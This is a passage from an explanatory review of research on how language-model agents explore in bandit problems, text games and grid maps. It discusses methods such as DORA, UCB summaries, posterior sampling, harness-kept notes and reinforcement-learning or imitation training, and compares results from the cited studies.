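| ReAct | 656 | 14 | 2,466 | 13 | 801 | 4 |
| DORA | 185 | 36 | 1,234 | 45 | 111 | 12 |

Compared with the zero-shot prompt, DORA reduced loops by about 70% in TextWorld, 52% in ScienceWorld and 86% in ALFWorld. The agent still rarely escaped the loops it entered. Even in TextWorld, it reached a new state within three steps after only one in five loops.

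The ALFWorld results directly test whether loops cause low scores. DORA removed most of Llama's loops, but the model seldom found the right actions to replace them, and its score rose only from 0 to 2.8, or one solved game in 36.

Part of the reduction in repeated actions follows from the method. The removal rule stops the agent from repeating an action at the same observation, which is what the count measures. But the rule applies only when the model chooses to explore, which Llama did on 4% of steps in TextWorld and 11% in ALFWorld. A few forced changes apparently had a lasting effect, plausibly because a new action changes the history, which may then change the next greedy choice.

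### Which parts of DORA matter

When Gurjar and colleagues replaced the model's own decisions about when to explore with the fixed schedule from the bandit, TextWorld scores fell from 43.0 to 5.8 for Qwen, from 41.9 to 21.0 for Llama and from 69.6 to 9.2 for Mistral. These are single runs, but the differences for Qwen and Mistral are too large to dismiss. The schedule concentrates exploration at the start, even if the agent already knows what to do, and allows little of it late in the game, when the agent may get stuck. Much of DORA's benefit therefore depends on exploring at the right moments.

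DORA's results also depend on scoring the candidate actions by plausibility. In another version, Qwen listed actions and decided when to explore as usual, but the program picked from the filtered candidates with equal probability. This version scored 15.3 in TextWorld, compared with 45.4 for full DORA and 29.2 for the zero-shot prompt. In ScienceWorld, the three scores were 11.5, 19.0 and 13.5. Picking from a varied list without regard to plausibility was therefore worse than not exploring at all.

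The exact formula matters less, at least in the bandit. Over 200 rounds, regret was 15.3 with the standard weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 19.3 using only the mean, and 16.9 using only the variance. With 20 runs per setting, these results don't establish that the standard weights are the best.

No published test runs the rest of DORA without the removal rule, so the rule's share of the gain is unknown. A natural comparison would remove repeated actions and always take the most probable remaining one, with no random draw. The closest existing evidence is from Gumaan, who banned the decoder from producing failed strings. This reduced repetition but did not increase the number of solved tasks.

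The rule can also remove a correct action, because the game can print the same text in different situations. If the player finds the key in another room and returns to the pantry, the game may print the same description as before. "Go north" would now work if the player used the key first, but the program would remove it from the list because it failed earlier. The agent could still choose "go north" by acting greedily.

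### New combinations that make nothing

An agent can also stop repeating itself and still explore badly. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, studied this with Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player combines two elements to make new ones. The game starts with water, fire, earth and air, and contains 720 elements. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so random combinations become less useful as the player's collection grows.

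Pan and colleagues tested three models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five runs at each. Each model had 500 attempts and was given its collection of elements and all its past attempts. GPT-4o found 35 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B found 25 and Llama 3.1 8B found 9. People found 42 in the same number of attempts.

Higher temperatures improved results moderately, and all three models did best at temperature 1. As the temperature rose, the larger models repeated failed combinations in a smaller share of their attempts, but most of the new combinations they tried instead also made nothing.

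Pan and colleagues tested how well an element's uncertainty and empowerment predicted whether a model would use it. Uncertainty is high for elements that the model has seldom used. Empowerment is an estimate of how many new elements an element could lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. Higher temperatures made the models favour seldom-used elements more, but had no measurable effect on their preference for empowering ones. More random choices will fall on seldom-used elements more often, so the models could use them more without judging uncertainty at all.

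OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with a fixed temperature of 1, found 177 elements. It repeated fewer combinations than the other models, and more of its new ones succeeded. Recipes for the game are available online, so o1 may have remembered some of them. But GPT-4o did best at the same temperature and still found far fewer elements, so o1's advantage cannot come from more random sampling. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did about as well as people. Before its 200th attempt, it considered dozens of combinations that it had already tried or could not make, then chose city and water, a new pair that also failed.

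## What prompts, summaries and outside bookkeeping change

A harness can also influence exploration through what it puts in the prompt. In the fishing example, where the agent has not yet tried west, the harness could add any of four things:

- an instruction to explore, such as "try spots you know little about";
- a request to reason before answering;
- a summary of the history, such as "north: 2 casts, average 1.00";
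- computed exploration values, such as "north: average 1.00, uncertainty bonus 0.71".

A model that is given an instruction or asked to reason still has to work out that it hasn't tried going west. The harness does part of that work when it supplies a summary or exploration values.

### Telling the model to explore

An agent with a low score may have explored badly, or it may have given up reward to learn. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, measured these two causes separately. Their agents moved through grids of rooms or mazes that contained balls worth 1 to 10 points. The layout stayed the same between episodes, and each episode ended when the agent collected three balls or ran out of moves. The researchers prompted the models to explore and gather information about the balls.

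After each episode, Grams and colleagues calculated the best return open to a player who knew only what the agent had seen so far. If R⋆ is the highest possible return, R(known) is this best return and R is what the agent earned, then

regret = [R⋆ − R(known)] + [R(known) − R].

The first bracket is the exploration gap, the reward lost to missing information. The second is the exploitation gap, the reward the agent could have collected with what it knew but didn't. Suppose the highest possible return is 15. An agent that earns 9, the most its knowledge allows, has a regret of 6, all of it from the exploration gap. If it then spends an episode exploring, it might earn only 3 but learn enough to earn 12 next time. Its regret for the exploring episode doubles to 12, but its exploration gap falls to 3.

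The table shows the gaps in the last episode in the grids, as shares of the highest possible return.

| Agent | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Share of states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.23 | 57% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 0.30 | 67% |
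| Mistral Large | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| o1-mini | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |

Mistral Large and o1-mini missed little of value. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 learned barely more than a randomly moving agent, and Gemma 2 9B learned much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's small exploitation gap suggests that it mostly kept collecting balls it had already found to be valuable, which also ended its episodes sooner. All models had larger exploration gaps in the mazes.

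Different wording had mixed effects. In a seven-by-seven grid, Grams and colleagues also told models to look for anything new, without mentioning the task. Mistral Large gave up more reward but had a similar exploration gap. Mistral 7B still had a gap of 57% in its last episode. Gemma 2 9B's gap was 26%, which they present as another failure. But with the ordinary instruction, its gap averaged 60% across all grid sizes, so the new wording may have helped.

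### Asking for reasoning

Reasoning helps only if the model draws the right conclusions from its history. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a raw list of rewards for five arms and asked for the arm with the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the list grew and the averages moved closer together, whereas GPT-5 mini made none. Newer models can therefore read a raw history more reliably than older ones, but picking the best average is the greedy choice, so this result doesn't show that newer models explore.

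Asking an older model to reason first could make its choices less accurate. In a harder task, where the best arm depended on two numbers that changed every round, GPT-4 read a condensed record of 4,000 rounds. It chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time when it answered directly, but about 60% to 85% when it reasoned first.

In a method called Reflexion, the model writes a note about a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (*Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents*, 2024) tested it on tasks that involved two apps on an Android phone and found that it did no better than running the failed tasks again. Arumugam and Griffiths (*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, 2025) observed a possible reason in two code-guessing games. Early notes contained only advice to try untested digits or letters. Later notes were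 specific, but by then most of the uncertainty was gone.

### Summaries and UCB values

Nie and colleagues compared raw histories, summaries and computed values on 16 bandits. These combined 5 or 20 arms, two kinds of reward, two levels of difficulty and two styles of name: codes such as "Video AA" or invented products such as "Supreme Sylvan Sandals". All their sample prompts include the statement that a good strategy must balance exploration and exploitation, so even the models given a raw history were told to explore.

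Nie and colleagues also built two contextual bandits, in which the best arm depends on information that changes every round. In each round, the agent recommends one of 10 or 30 popular films to a new user. The prompt gives the user's age, occupation and home county, along with five numbers that represent the user's taste. The researchers generated the ratings from these numbers with a linear formula. The reference strategy is LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts each film's rating by linear regression and adds a bonus for the uncertainty of the prediction.

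When the harness supplies UCB values, the prompt lists both terms of the index for each arm, so the model only has to add them and pick the arm with the highest total.

To combine results from different tasks, Nie and colleagues compared every pair of agents on every task, with 30 runs each, and counted a win only if one agent earned significantly more reward than the other. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. The rate therefore depends on which other agents took part, and even an ideal agent could fall short of 100%.

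| Win rate | Gemma 2 2B, bandits | Gemma 2 9B, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Flash, bandits | Gemini 1.5 Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% | – | – |
| UCB values | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |

UCB itself won 90.6% of its comparisons in the bandits, and LinUCB won 96.4% in the film tasks. In the bandits, the summary helped both Gemini models, but adding UCB values to it did not help them further. The Gemma models did badly with every format.

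A flaw in the prompts may have contributed to this. In the sample prompts that Nie and colleagues print, an untried arm has the same bonus as an arm tried once. A model that added the numbers correctly would return to an arm that had just given a reward, whereas UCB would try the untried arm first. If the experiments used the same values, their prompts gave untried arms too small a bonus.

In the film tasks, supplying the values improved performance substantially. But the values include the regression's prediction of each rating, and Harris and Slivkins found that language models are worse than linear regression at this kind of prediction. The gain may therefore come mostly from better exploitation. Nie and colleagues did not test the predictions without the exploration bonuses, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

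A summary also did not make Gemini 1.5 Pro behave like UCB. Averaged over the bandits with rewards of 0 and 1, Pro's rescaled minimum share was 0.79 after 100 rounds and 0.105 after 1,000. With 20 arms, the least-used arm would have had about four trials by round 100 and only about five by round 1,000, compared with about four and eight for UCB. Pro did explore at the start, but over the whole run it chose the best arm in only 23.5% of rounds, compared with 65.0% for UCB. For the last 250 rounds, these rates work out to about 25% and 72%. Pro had stopped sampling some arms, usually without settling on the best one.

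### Demonstrations and distillation

Nie and colleagues then put five complete runs by UCB into the prompt as demonstrations. In the bandits, this raised Flash's win rate with summaries from 34.8% to 50.2% but lowered Pro's from 60.0% to 56.4%. In the film tasks with LinUCB values, Flash's win rate rose from 46.4% to 60.7% and Pro's fell from 64.3% to 25.0%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the examples disrupted the larger model's chain of thought. However, in several of the bandit prompts they told the models to give only an arm's name, with no explanation, so it is unclear how much reasoning there was to disrupt.

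They also trained Flash to reproduce the algorithm's choices, which is known as distillation. At each point in a recorded run, training raises the probability of the arm that UCB chose next. The quantity it minimises is

−log π(UCB's choice | history),

averaged over all rounds, where π is the probability the model gives that choice. The training data contained 50 runs for each kind of bandit and 200 for the films.

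In the bandits, Flash trained on raw histories from one difficult 20-arm problem won 65.6% of its comparisons without a summary, more than Pro won with any prompt. Training on an easy five-arm problem instead gave 54.5%. The benefit of this easier training carried over to the 20-arm bandits, where Flash won 48.4%, compared with 34.0% for untrained Flash with a summary.

Training on histories with UCB values worked much worse in the bandits (28.3%), slightly below the result for untrained Flash with the same values. Nie and colleagues suggest that raw histories contain more for the model to learn from. The films gave the opposite result, as these win rates for Flash show:

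| Training | Tested on raw history | Tested with LinUCB values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| On raw histories | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| On histories with values | 28.6% | 89.3% |

Flash could learn to explore from a list of past results in a plain bandit, but in the film tasks it came close to LinUCB only when a program had already done the regression.

### Notes for finding the way on a map

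Newer models still gain from notes when they must search a space step by step. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that move through a grid and must complete tasks in the right order. The agents don't know the tasks' locations or order at the start. Each task has a random name, such as "9J7T", so general knowledge doesn't help. At each step, the agent learns which directions are open and whether its current cell contains a task.

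To identify moves that no sensible strategy would make, Park and colleagues count a move as an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. Useful destinations are unvisited cells next to those the agent has visited, and known tasks that are ready to complete. Once the final task is ready, it becomes the only useful destination.

An agent walking back and forth between two distant destinations would escape this rule, because every step brings it closer to one of them. A second rule therefore looks at the agent's path since it last entered a new cell or completed a task. It computes

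S = c + e + n,

where c is the number of separate loops in the path, e counts crossings of the same edge beyond the second, and n counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. If there are several destinations, any move that increases S is an error, unless it makes progress. For example, an agent might step north from a junction, return, step south and return, all through cells it has already visited. The last step is its third visit to the junction, so n rises and the step counts as an error. A single look down a side passage doesn't.

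An error counts as an exploration error if no task is ready, and as an exploitation error if the final task is ready or no unvisited cells remain. When the agent could reasonably do either, the error counts as both. Each total is divided by the number of steps that called for that kind of action.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. This is partly a result of the design, since an agent cannot finish without finding the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map, but in the second half of a run Opus headed for known tasks, while Gemini kept visiting new cells on the way.

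Park and colleagues also compared prompts for GPT-4.1 that differed in one sentence. Telling the model to prioritise unvisited cells led to the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate, so a simple instruction can help if it specifies what exploring means.

The larger improvement came from a program that listed, at every step, the visited cells, the reachable unvisited cells, the obstacles, the tasks found so far and the tasks ready to complete.

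| Model | Notes | Maps solved | Exploration error rate | Exploitation error rate | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 52% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94 |
| | Yes | 89% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 93 |
| | Yes | 93% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66 |

With 27 runs per condition, these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Park and colleagues point out that all the facts in the notes were already in the history.

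### Visit counts on a phone

Xing and colleagues had tried a simpler kind of note in 2024. GPT-4 often repeated mistaken actions in their phone tasks, so they added to the prompt the number of times it had been in the current state and the number of times it had taken a given action there. They took the idea from UCB but left out the formula, so the model had to decide how to use the counts.

With the counts, the success rate improved by 27%. Without them, GPT-4 explored worse as the step limit rose from 5 to 45, but with them it kept improving. Xing and colleagues tested this only on the Camera app, which they chose because GPT-4 repeated itself most there. Their benchmark has 164 single-app tasks across 13 apps, so the improvement was probably measured on a small number of tasks.

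### Posterior sampling through model calls

Arumugam and Griffiths left the bookkeeping to the model and put the strategy in the harness. They divided posterior sampling among three kinds of call:

1. One call reads a written description of what the agent believes and how sure it is, and produces one specific guess about how the world works.
2. Another call chooses actions as if that guess were true.
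3. At the end of the episode, a third call updates the description with what happened.

None of these calls asks the model to explore, because the random guesses already produce exploration.

They first tested this with GPT-4o on the hard five-arm bandit, in 20 runs of 100 rounds. At temperatures up to 1, the guesses often favoured the arm with the most successes, and the agent behaved much like the greedy strategy. At 1.2, it had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, although 100 rounds are too few to show that it would stay ahead. Raising the temperature worked here because the added randomness affected the numbers that determined the choice, not just the wording of a thought.

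In one of the guessing games, the agent has eight attempts to find a code of three different digits. After each digit, it learns whether the digit is correct, misplaced or absent. Posterior sampling here means guessing any code that fits all the clues so far. The posterior-sampling agent did better than Reflexion and two other methods in this game and in the word game Wordle. In Wordle, the best of the other methods had no significant advantage over posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

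The method still depends on how well the model keeps its own records. In RiverSwim, an agent can collect a tiny reward downstream or swim against the current towards a large one. Even with a river three positions long, GPT-4o could not maintain the detailed beliefs the method required. OpenAI's o1-mini could, and its regret was similar to that of conventional posterior sampling, but its planning failed on a longer river.

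### How much of the work moves outside the model

Much of this evidence supports the idea that successful prompts work by doing part of the exploration for the agent. Lists of what is left to try seem especially useful. Park and colleagues' notes include such a list, and so do the summaries that JafariRaviz and colleagues used to improve results in HillSearch. In Karim and Keon's protein search, such a list reduced repetition far more than a running summary did.

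On the maps, a standard search program in the harness could visit all N open cells in at most 2(N − 1) moves, well within the limit of 3N, without any language model. A high success rate with notes is therefore weak evidence that the model can explore on its own.

But the explanation doesn't fit every case. Flash learned to explore bandits from raw histories, and the strongest models solved every map without notes, so a model can do this work itself. Doing the calculation for a model isn't always enough either, since Pro had both UCB numbers for every arm and still did much worse than UCB.

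One reply is that keeping notes is a legitimate part of an agent. A surveyor who draws a map is no worse at exploring for using paper, and users care about the performance of the whole system. This is a good argument for adding notes, but a less convincing defence of the model's own ability when a designer wrote the program that keeps them.

### When the history has no short summary

The designer also has to know what to record. A bandit with K arms needs only 2K numbers, an average and a count for each arm, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues warned in 2024 that outside summaries may not be possible in more complex settings. Even a complete summary can be of little use to a language model. In the film tasks, LinUCB can compress its history into running averages and covariances, but Nie and colleagues did not show these to the models because they would be hard to interpret.

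Harris and Slivkins tried more readable substitutes, which kept only the past rounds most similar to the current one, grouped similar rounds and reported averages, or combined the two. With five arms and five numbers describing each round, GPT-4o did little better than chance when given the averages. It chose correctly about 50% of the time with the similar rounds and 60% with the combination, while linear regression did clearly better.

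Visit counts raise a different problem, because the program has to recognise when the agent is back in the same state. Incoming data may change a phone screen when nothing relevant has happened. A text game may describe two different states in the same words, which is also a problem for DORA's removal rule. And if the agent can type any command, the program cannot list all the untried ones.

A language model can help by suggesting which options are worth trying. Harris and Slivkins had models pick a few films from a catalogue of 1,682, then ran UCB on that shortlist for 1,000 rounds. With ten films, the average reward was 0.67 for Qwen2.5's choices, 0.74 for Mistral 7B's and 0.57 for random ones. When models suggested titles for research papers or answers to open-ended questions, asking for varied suggestions made little difference.

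An algorithm that works from such a list can find the best option only if the list contains it. Arumugam and Griffiths encountered this problem when their agent had to diagnose customers' technical faults. GPT-4o first listed possible causes but sometimes left out the real one, and posterior sampling then had no clear advantage over the other methods. Posterior sampling did far better when the researchers made sure the list included the real cause.

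## What training changes

Training changes a model's weights, which prompts, notes and decoding settings do not. Researchers have used two kinds of training to make models explore. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce the choices of an expert algorithm. Nie and colleagues, for example, distilled UCB into Gemini 1.5 Flash. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the task itself, and training makes what it wrote in the runs that went well more likely.

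### Learning from the agent's own runs

Several of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent plays the same task several times, for example eight. If run i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training raises the probability of tokens from runs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens from the other runs. A related method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), credits each action with the rewards that followed it.

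If the agent casts only at north in all eight runs of the fishing example, some runs will yield more fish by luck, and training will reinforce the actions in those luckier runs. Because no run includes a cast at west, the update can't favour west, however good the fishing is there. Imitation avoids this problem because UCB's recorded runs include trials of every arm. But it needs an expert to copy, and nobody has an equivalent of UCB for most text games.

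### Gemma 2 after reinforcement learning

Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 stopped trying new arms early. They then trained the 2B and 9B models with a form of PPO for 30,000 updates. Each batch of runs used 16 bandits from a pool of 512, with 50 rounds per bandit. The model reasoned before each choice and lost 5 units of reward if its reply contained no valid action.

Regret fell at both model sizes. With ten arms, the 2B model's action coverage fell at first and was below its starting level after 10,000 updates, but it ended 12 percentage points above that level, at about half of the arms. In a shorter experiment, training would have appeared to reduce exploration.

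Training also weakened frequency bias. On histories that repeated an arm up to ten times, the share of choices that went to that arm fell from 70% to 35%, while the share that went to arms that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8% to 35%. Those arms include poor ones as well as untried ones, so the result supports reduced copying more strongly than improved exploration. On histories with many more repetitions, the model still favoured the frequent arm.

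Schmied and colleagues then compared seven ways to add exploration. Forcing the model to try every arm at the start helped most, and brought the untrained 27B model close to UCB. Giving the 2B model a bonus of 1 during training whenever it tried an arm for the first time in a run raised its coverage from 50% to 70% and lowered its regret further. The arms' mean rewards lay between 0 and 1, so the bonus roughly offset the largest expected loss from trying a bad arm once.

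Imitation worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning here. After training on 1.6 million of UCB's choices, the 2B model had about the same regret as UCB, with or without written reasoning.

### Four ways to train on a bandit

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, examined what such models learn. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on five-arm bandits with 50 rounds, giving them a summarised history and room to reason. One set of models trained on normally distributed rewards and another on rewards of 0 and 1. Each set included four kinds of training:

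- **Payoff reward.** PPO with the reward that the chosen arm actually paid.
- **Regret-based reward.** PPO with a score that depends only on the arm's true mean: 1 for the best arm, 0 for the worst and a proportionate value in between.
- **UCB-matching reward.** PPO with 1 if the model chose the same arm as UCB would have, and 0 otherwise.
- **Imitation.** Supervised training on about 32,000 of UCB's decisions, each with the calculation written out.

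The regret-based reward removes luck from the score. If three arms have means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, choosing the middle one always scores (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4, regardless of the outcome of that pull. The experimenter can compute this because they know the means. The UCB-matching reward doesn't constrain how the model arrives at UCB's choice.

Chen and colleagues tested each model in 64 runs of 300 rounds, six times the training length. These are the results for the 7B models trained and tested on normally distributed rewards. The last column gives the number of suffix failures from round 150 on.

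| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Best arm chosen | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy strategy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Payoff reward | 0.81 | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 4.7% |
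| Regret-based reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 81.1% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| UCB-matching reward | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| Imitation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |

Over 300 rounds, the untrained model earned about 75 units less than UCB. Training with the payoff and regret-based rewards reduced that shortfall to about 9 units, slightly better than Thompson sampling, and the two kinds of training based on UCB removed it. The skill therefore carried over to runs much longer than those the models had trained on.

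### Lower regret, more abandoned arms

All four trained models abandoned the best arm in some runs, which the untrained model never did. Much like GPT-4 in 2024, the trained models also chose the best arm almost always in some runs and hardly ever in the rest.

With 64 runs, the percentages represent very few failures. The UCB-matching model failed in six runs and the untrained model in none, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 70 if both were equally prone to fail. Chen and colleagues also write that the trained models fail more often than UCB, but the payoff-trained model did not, and the difference between the UCB-matching model's six failures and UCB's three could easily be due to chance.

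The untrained 7B model was not a good explorer either. It made the greedy choice in only 65% of rounds, and after 300 rounds it still missed the best arm more than a third of the time. It therefore avoided suffix failures partly by making poor use of what it had learned, and some increase in greedy choices was an improvement. The untrained 3B model was much greedier at the start of its runs and had suffix failures in 12.5% of them. Training lowered that rate to 1.6% with the regret-based reward, 7.8% with the payoff reward and 9.4% with imitation, but raised it to 17.2% with the UCB-matching reward.

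The effect of training on early commitment therefore depends on how the model behaved before training. Average reward is a poor measure of early commitment at both sizes, because the greedy strategy and Thompson sampling again earned nearly the same reward.

In an invented example, a careful agent explores in every run of the hard five-arm problem and has a regret of 20 after 300 rounds. A hasty agent finds the best arm quickly in 90 runs out of 100, with a regret of 10. In the other ten runs, it settles on a bad arm at once and loses 0.2 per round.

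| Regret | After 300 rounds | After 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, every run | 20 | 35 |
| Hasty agent, 90 good runs | 10 | 10 |
| Hasty agent, 10 failed runs | 60 | 600 |
| Hasty agent, average | 15 | 69 |

The hasty agent has the better average after 300 rounds, and its median run is better at both horizons. Training that stops each run after 50 rounds would favour it even more, because a failed run could then lose at most 10 units.

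### Why copying UCB made the model greedier

UCB makes the greedy choice in 83% of its first 50 rounds on these bandits. A model that always made the greedy choice on UCB's histories would earn 83% of the available reward for matching UCB without ever exploring. Chen and colleagues argue that these frequent, easy matches outweigh the few rounds in which UCB explores.

The model's written reasoning supports this. In 98% of its replies, the 7B model trained on normally distributed rewards used a formula of its own:

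average reward + C·√(ln(n + 1) / n),

where n is the number of times it had tried that arm and C is a constant. UCB has the logarithm of the total number of rounds in that place. With C = 1, UCB's bonus for an arm tried twice grows from 1.40 in round 50 to 1.69 in round 300, so UCB eventually returns to the arm. In the model's version the bonus stays at 0.74, and an arm with two unlucky trials may never get a third.

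The model also made calculation errors. In one printed reply, it gave the bonus for two trials as 0.549, which is what the formula gives without the square root. Early in training, its replies had included the correct UCB formula, often with wrong arithmetic. Chen and colleagues suggest that training then penalised the use of the correct formula because of the arithmetic errors.

The models trained on rewards of 0 and 1 learned an exploration bonus of C/√n. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reference version of UCB used the same form and rarely abandoned the best arm, which makes this result less worrying.

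### Other bandits

The trained 7B models also did well with ten arms, where the untrained model's choices stopped improving early. Models trained on one type of reward generally kept much of their advantage when tested on the other, though the payoff and regret-based models had more very bad runs in those tests.

Imitation failed in one direction, from rewards of 0 and 1 to normally distributed rewards. The model trained on 0s and 1s had never seen a negative number, and it miscalculated when one appeared. On one set of bandits with normally distributed rewards, it chose, 78% of the time, an arm other than the one it had just calculated to be best. This rose to 89% when Chen and colleagues lowered all the arms' mean rewards by 1, and fell to 44% when they raised them by 1.

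Most of the trained models performed worse when rewards were noisier. When noise increases but the arms' means stay close together, an agent needs more trials to tell the arms apart, so models that had learned to decide quickly did poorly. The payoff-trained model, which had trained on noisy rewards without UCB's guidance, had a slight advantage.

### Training on many kinds of task

A model that practises on different tasks might learn a more general habit of gathering information. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of text tasks, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and a bandit. They had Llama 3.1 8B play most tasks 20 times at a high temperature, with improbable tokens filtered out. Without using an expert algorithm, they trained the model on its successful runs, then trained it to prefer the quickest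 successful run of each task over a randomly chosen worse one.

Averaged over the ten groups, the success rate rose 47% relative to its original value, and the model needed fewer turns. To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left out one group at a time during training and tested the model on that group. The trained model improved on every left-out group they report, though only slightly on Mastermind, a code-guessing game.

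In the bandit group, the agent has 20 trials and then names the arm it thinks is best. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training on data that contained no bandits. This is evidence of transfer, but 62% is not a high score. With five arms, as in the sample prompt, an agent that tried each arm four times and named the one with the best average would be right about 75% of the time.

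Part of the gain may also come from better-formatted replies, because several of the other groups train the same reply format and a single malformed reply counted as failure. If 2% of replies were malformed, 35% of 21-turn runs would fail for that reason alone.

The model improved less on the bandit task from Krishnamurthy and colleagues, where every trial affects regret. With few arms, its regret was lower than the untrained model's, but this advantage disappeared as the number of arms grew.

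### Finding better runs to learn from

Reinforcement learning needs varied runs to learn from. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most language-model training gets this variety mainly from random token sampling, which engineers adjust through temperature and rewards for entropy. The variety shrinks as training concentrates probability on rewarded replies. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) cites earlier studies in which entropy collapsed early and stayed low, but finds that entropy surges repeatedly when the model trains as an agent. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), rewarding entropy directly made entropy explode and training unstable.

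In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had the model write a short strategy before each action, to vary its actions and not just its wording. During training, they sampled the strategy at a high temperature and the rest of the reply at a lower one. They also sometimes showed the model a strategy that had failed earlier on the same task and told it to criticise that strategy and write a different one, or showed it a successful strategy to build on.

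The baseline, ordinary GRPO, used the same strategy prompt without the mixed temperatures or the earlier strategies. The table shows success rates on tasks the models had not trained on, in the three environments that the agent reads as text.

| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | Strategy-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in unseen houses | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through code (AppWorld) | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |
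| Hard programming problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |

The untrained model solved 69% of the programming problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best ordinary method reached a success rate of 64%, while strategy-guided training reached 73%, so the model learned to solve problems it had practically never solved before. Rewarding entropy made the tokens more varied but did not raise the success rate above the untrained model's 69%. Using the high temperature for the whole reply worked less well than using it only for the strategy.

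These gains carried over to new tasks within each environment. But the agent explored during training, and the tests measured only success, so they don't show whether the trained agent explores an unfamiliar house better or just knows more about how such tasks work.

### Task rewards and unfamiliar rooms

Ye, Shi and colleagues (*Look Before You Leap*, 2026) measured exploration separately from success. They put agents into ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft (a game about crafting items) without a task and told them to learn as much as they could in up to 100 steps. They listed the places, objects and possible interactions in each game's internal data, and defined an agent's coverage as the share of that list it discovered.

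Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only completed tasks, lowered average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the drop came from agents stopping early. Depending on the game, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37 to 63 steps before training and 7 to 12 afterwards. In one example, a trained agent looked at a bedroom and immediately declared itself done. These models had partly lost the ability to act without a task, which is not quite the same as exploring badly while pursuing one.

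Ye and colleagues then added one training run with no task for every five ordinary runs, and set its reward equal to the model's coverage. They tested the models both directly and after letting them explore freely and write themselves notes from that exploration. The table shows average success in the three games.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
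|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task reward | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage reward | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the task reward. The coverage reward added two or three points, and exploring first added about two more, though only for models that had trained with it. The other models had the same chance to explore and gained nothing, so the extra steps alone can't explain the benefit.

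The mixed training also changed how agents failed. In failed runs, the rate of repeated actions was 63.4% after task-only training and 24.9% after mixed training, and the loop rate fell from 16.0% to 7.7%. One task-only agent ended a game by trying five times to cool a mug in a fridge that was in another part of the room. The two models failed different sets of games, so the games themselves may explain some of the difference.

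The transfer test used altered versions of ALFWorld in which objects had been moved, containers now had to be opened first, or misleading duplicates had been added. The task-only model did much worse on these versions, while the mixed-training model that explored first had the highest success rate and the smallest drop. This is evidence that that model relied less on remembered layouts, although the test still used a game it had trained on.

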